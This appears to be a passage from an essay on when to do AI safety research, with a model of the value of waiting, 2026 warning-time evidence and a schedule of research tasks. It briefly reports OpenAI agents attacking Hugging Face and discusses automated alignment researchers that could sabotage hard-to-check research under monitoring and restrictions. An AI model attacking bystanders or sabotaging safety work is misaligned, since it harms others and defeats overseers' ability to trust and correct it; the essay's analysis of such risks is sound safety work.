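In general, if the architecture changes with probability q, a share t of the work transfers, and waiting multiplies productivity by k, waiting wins when

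s > (1 − q × (1 − t)) / k

| Assumptions | Value that early work keeps | Waiting wins if the chance of enough time is above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (q = 0.4, t = 0.3, k = 2) | 72% | 36% |
| The architecture will probably change (q = 0.9) | 37% | 18.5% |
| It will probably change, but most work transfers (q = 0.9, t = 0.8) | 82% | 41% |
| Waiting adds only 20% to productivity (k = 1.2) | 72% | 60% |
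| Waiting makes work ten times as productive (k = 10) | 72% | 7.2% |

Uncertainty about the architecture affects the threshold less than k does. If the group went from being sure the architecture would stay the same to being sure it would change, the threshold would fall from 50% to 15%. Switching between the two values of k in the last rows moves it from 60% to about 7%. Hanson and Ord both expect later work to be much more productive, so they could recommend waiting even to someone who was sure the transformer would stay.

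The share that transfers also differs greatly between kinds of work. Better protection against the theft of weights should apply to almost any trained network, so t is close to 1 and the threshold is near 50%. A method for reading written reasoning would be useless on a model that doesn't write its reasoning down, so the threshold is 30%. A group with a single view about when AI will arrive could therefore sensibly work on protecting weights now and postpone some of the work on reading reasoning.

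The example makes waiting look better than it is because it treats every unit of work as equally valuable. Cotton-Barratt's point about diminishing returns can reverse the result. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of useful work, so that four times the work brings only twice the benefit, and there is an even chance of having enough time. Under the simple rule, the group should wait, since 50% is above 36%. With diminishing returns, the expected benefit is 0.71 from waiting and 0.85 from working now. (For simplicity, this treats the 72% as certain.) The expected benefit is highest, at 0.88, if the group spends about 56% of its effort now and saves the rest. It then has some work ready if time runs out, and can still use what it learns later if it doesn't.

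The group also has some control over how likely it is to have enough time. A little early forecasting can reveal that it has less time than it thought. It must also decide what to wait for. It may have years left if it waits only for a published design, whereas waiting until a system has already done something dangerous would give it much more knowledge but much less time to use it.

### How much warning 2026 has given

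OpenAI's ratings of its own models provide one measure of warning time. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI described this in the system card as a precaution. GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach "Critical" on 1 September, just under seven months later. The gap is six months if counted to OpenAI's first warning about Astra in August.

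This is a single interval in one field, and OpenAI both set the two thresholds and decided when its models had crossed them. Because the first rating was precautionary, GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached the High level, and if so, the true interval was even shorter. OpenAI's pause on some internal work with Astra also suggests that the safeguards were not all in place when the model was ready.

If a severe danger follows a mild one by seven months, there is enough time to retrain a classifier or tighten a sandbox, but not much for research that has to proceed in stages or for a new law. Preparation that takes two years would have to start about a year and a half before the mild danger appears. At that point researchers would have to work from the design or from general principles, because no system would yet have shown the behaviour that worried them.

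OpenAI introduced new monitoring within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and it could design that monitoring around what the agents had done. Years of abstract discussion had not produced it. Hanson could fairly cite this in defence of his method, but the method worked because the damage was limited. The system was also of a familiar kind, for which OpenAI already had classifiers, tools and experienced staff. A team dealing with a new architecture would have to develop some of these first.

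The attack also weakens one of Hanson's reasons for being relaxed. In 2022 he argued that he need not worry much if other people lose control of their AI, just as he isn't especially threatened when another firm's managers stop obeying its owners. He made a partial exception for things like cars and nuclear power plants, which can hurt bystanders, but thought liability insurance would deal with those. Hugging Face was a bystander, and insurance might compensate a company for an attack of that size, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe.

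### If AI systems do the safety research

The best new argument for waiting is that safety research may soon become much faster. By August 2026 Anthropic had automated alignment researchers, AI systems that research how to make AI act as its developers intend. If a company can run thousands of these, they might later do in a few days what would take a person a year now. This would be a large increase in k in the worked example.

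However, whatever automates safety research will probably automate the rest of AI research too, which reduces s, the chance of having enough time. Under the simple rule, only the product of s and the productivity of later work matters. If automation makes later work five times as productive, it strengthens the case for waiting only if s stays above a fifth of its original value.

People also have to be able to trust the results. Shah and colleagues describe bootstrapping, in which aligned AI systems help to align the next generation better than humans would. This depends on their first line of defence against misalignment, which is training the model to have the right goals, so that it tries its best at the research. Their second line of defence, monitoring and restricting a model that may have the wrong goals, isn't enough. Restrictions can stop the model from causing severe harm, but they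 can't make it do good work, and it could sabotage research that is too new for people to check easily. If automated researchers are ten times as productive, but there is only a 20% chance that people can trust them and their work is useless otherwise, the average gain is only twofold.

Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research, and contrast this with OpenAI's 2022 plan, which focused on automating that research. People will still have to align the first automated researchers well enough to rely on them.

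Safety research on today's architecture has a value that the worked example leaves out. The first AI systems to do a large share of safety research will probably be language models similar to today's. If a later generation has a completely different architecture, these models may study it and build its safeguards. A method for checking whether a transformer is doing honest research might not work at all on its successor, so the method's t would be zero. But it would still help make the successor safe by making the models doing the research reliable.

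Human researchers could also postpone more of the work that machines may soon do cheaply and that people can check, such as running the same standard test on many variants of a model, translating an existing tool to a new architecture, or searching for faults in a long proof. They could then spend their time on problems where a mistake would be hard to spot.

### What to start when

People disagree about waiting mostly because they treat safety research as one kind of work. The table divides it by the earliest point at which researchers can do it well. "A design becomes visible" means that researchers know a proposed architecture's parts and training method and have results from small models. If a company develops a design in secret, outsiders may reach that point much later than the company does.

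| When to start | Work | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Securing weights, isolating systems and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do | It applies to almost any system that runs on computers |
| Now | Testing which safety methods work on hybrid, recurrent and diffusion models | The models already exist, and the results show what each method depends on |
| Now | Learning to align automated researchers and check their work | Later safety research may depend on them |
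| Now | Tracking new architectures, training specialists and preparing laws | These take years, and they remain useful if the forecast is wrong |
| When a design becomes visible | Analysing how its particular parts and objectives could fail | It needs a definite design but no finished system |
| When a design becomes visible | Measuring its advantage over existing architectures at several scales | One small experiment can hide an advantage that grows |
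| When a design becomes visible | Adapting monitors and interpretability tools, and opposing the design if nobody can | Changing course is easiest before companies depend on it |
| When a system exists | Finding out what it can do and attacking its safeguards | Only the trained system can show its abilities |
| When a system exists | Setting alarm levels and completing the safety case | Both require measurements of the system in its actual surroundings |
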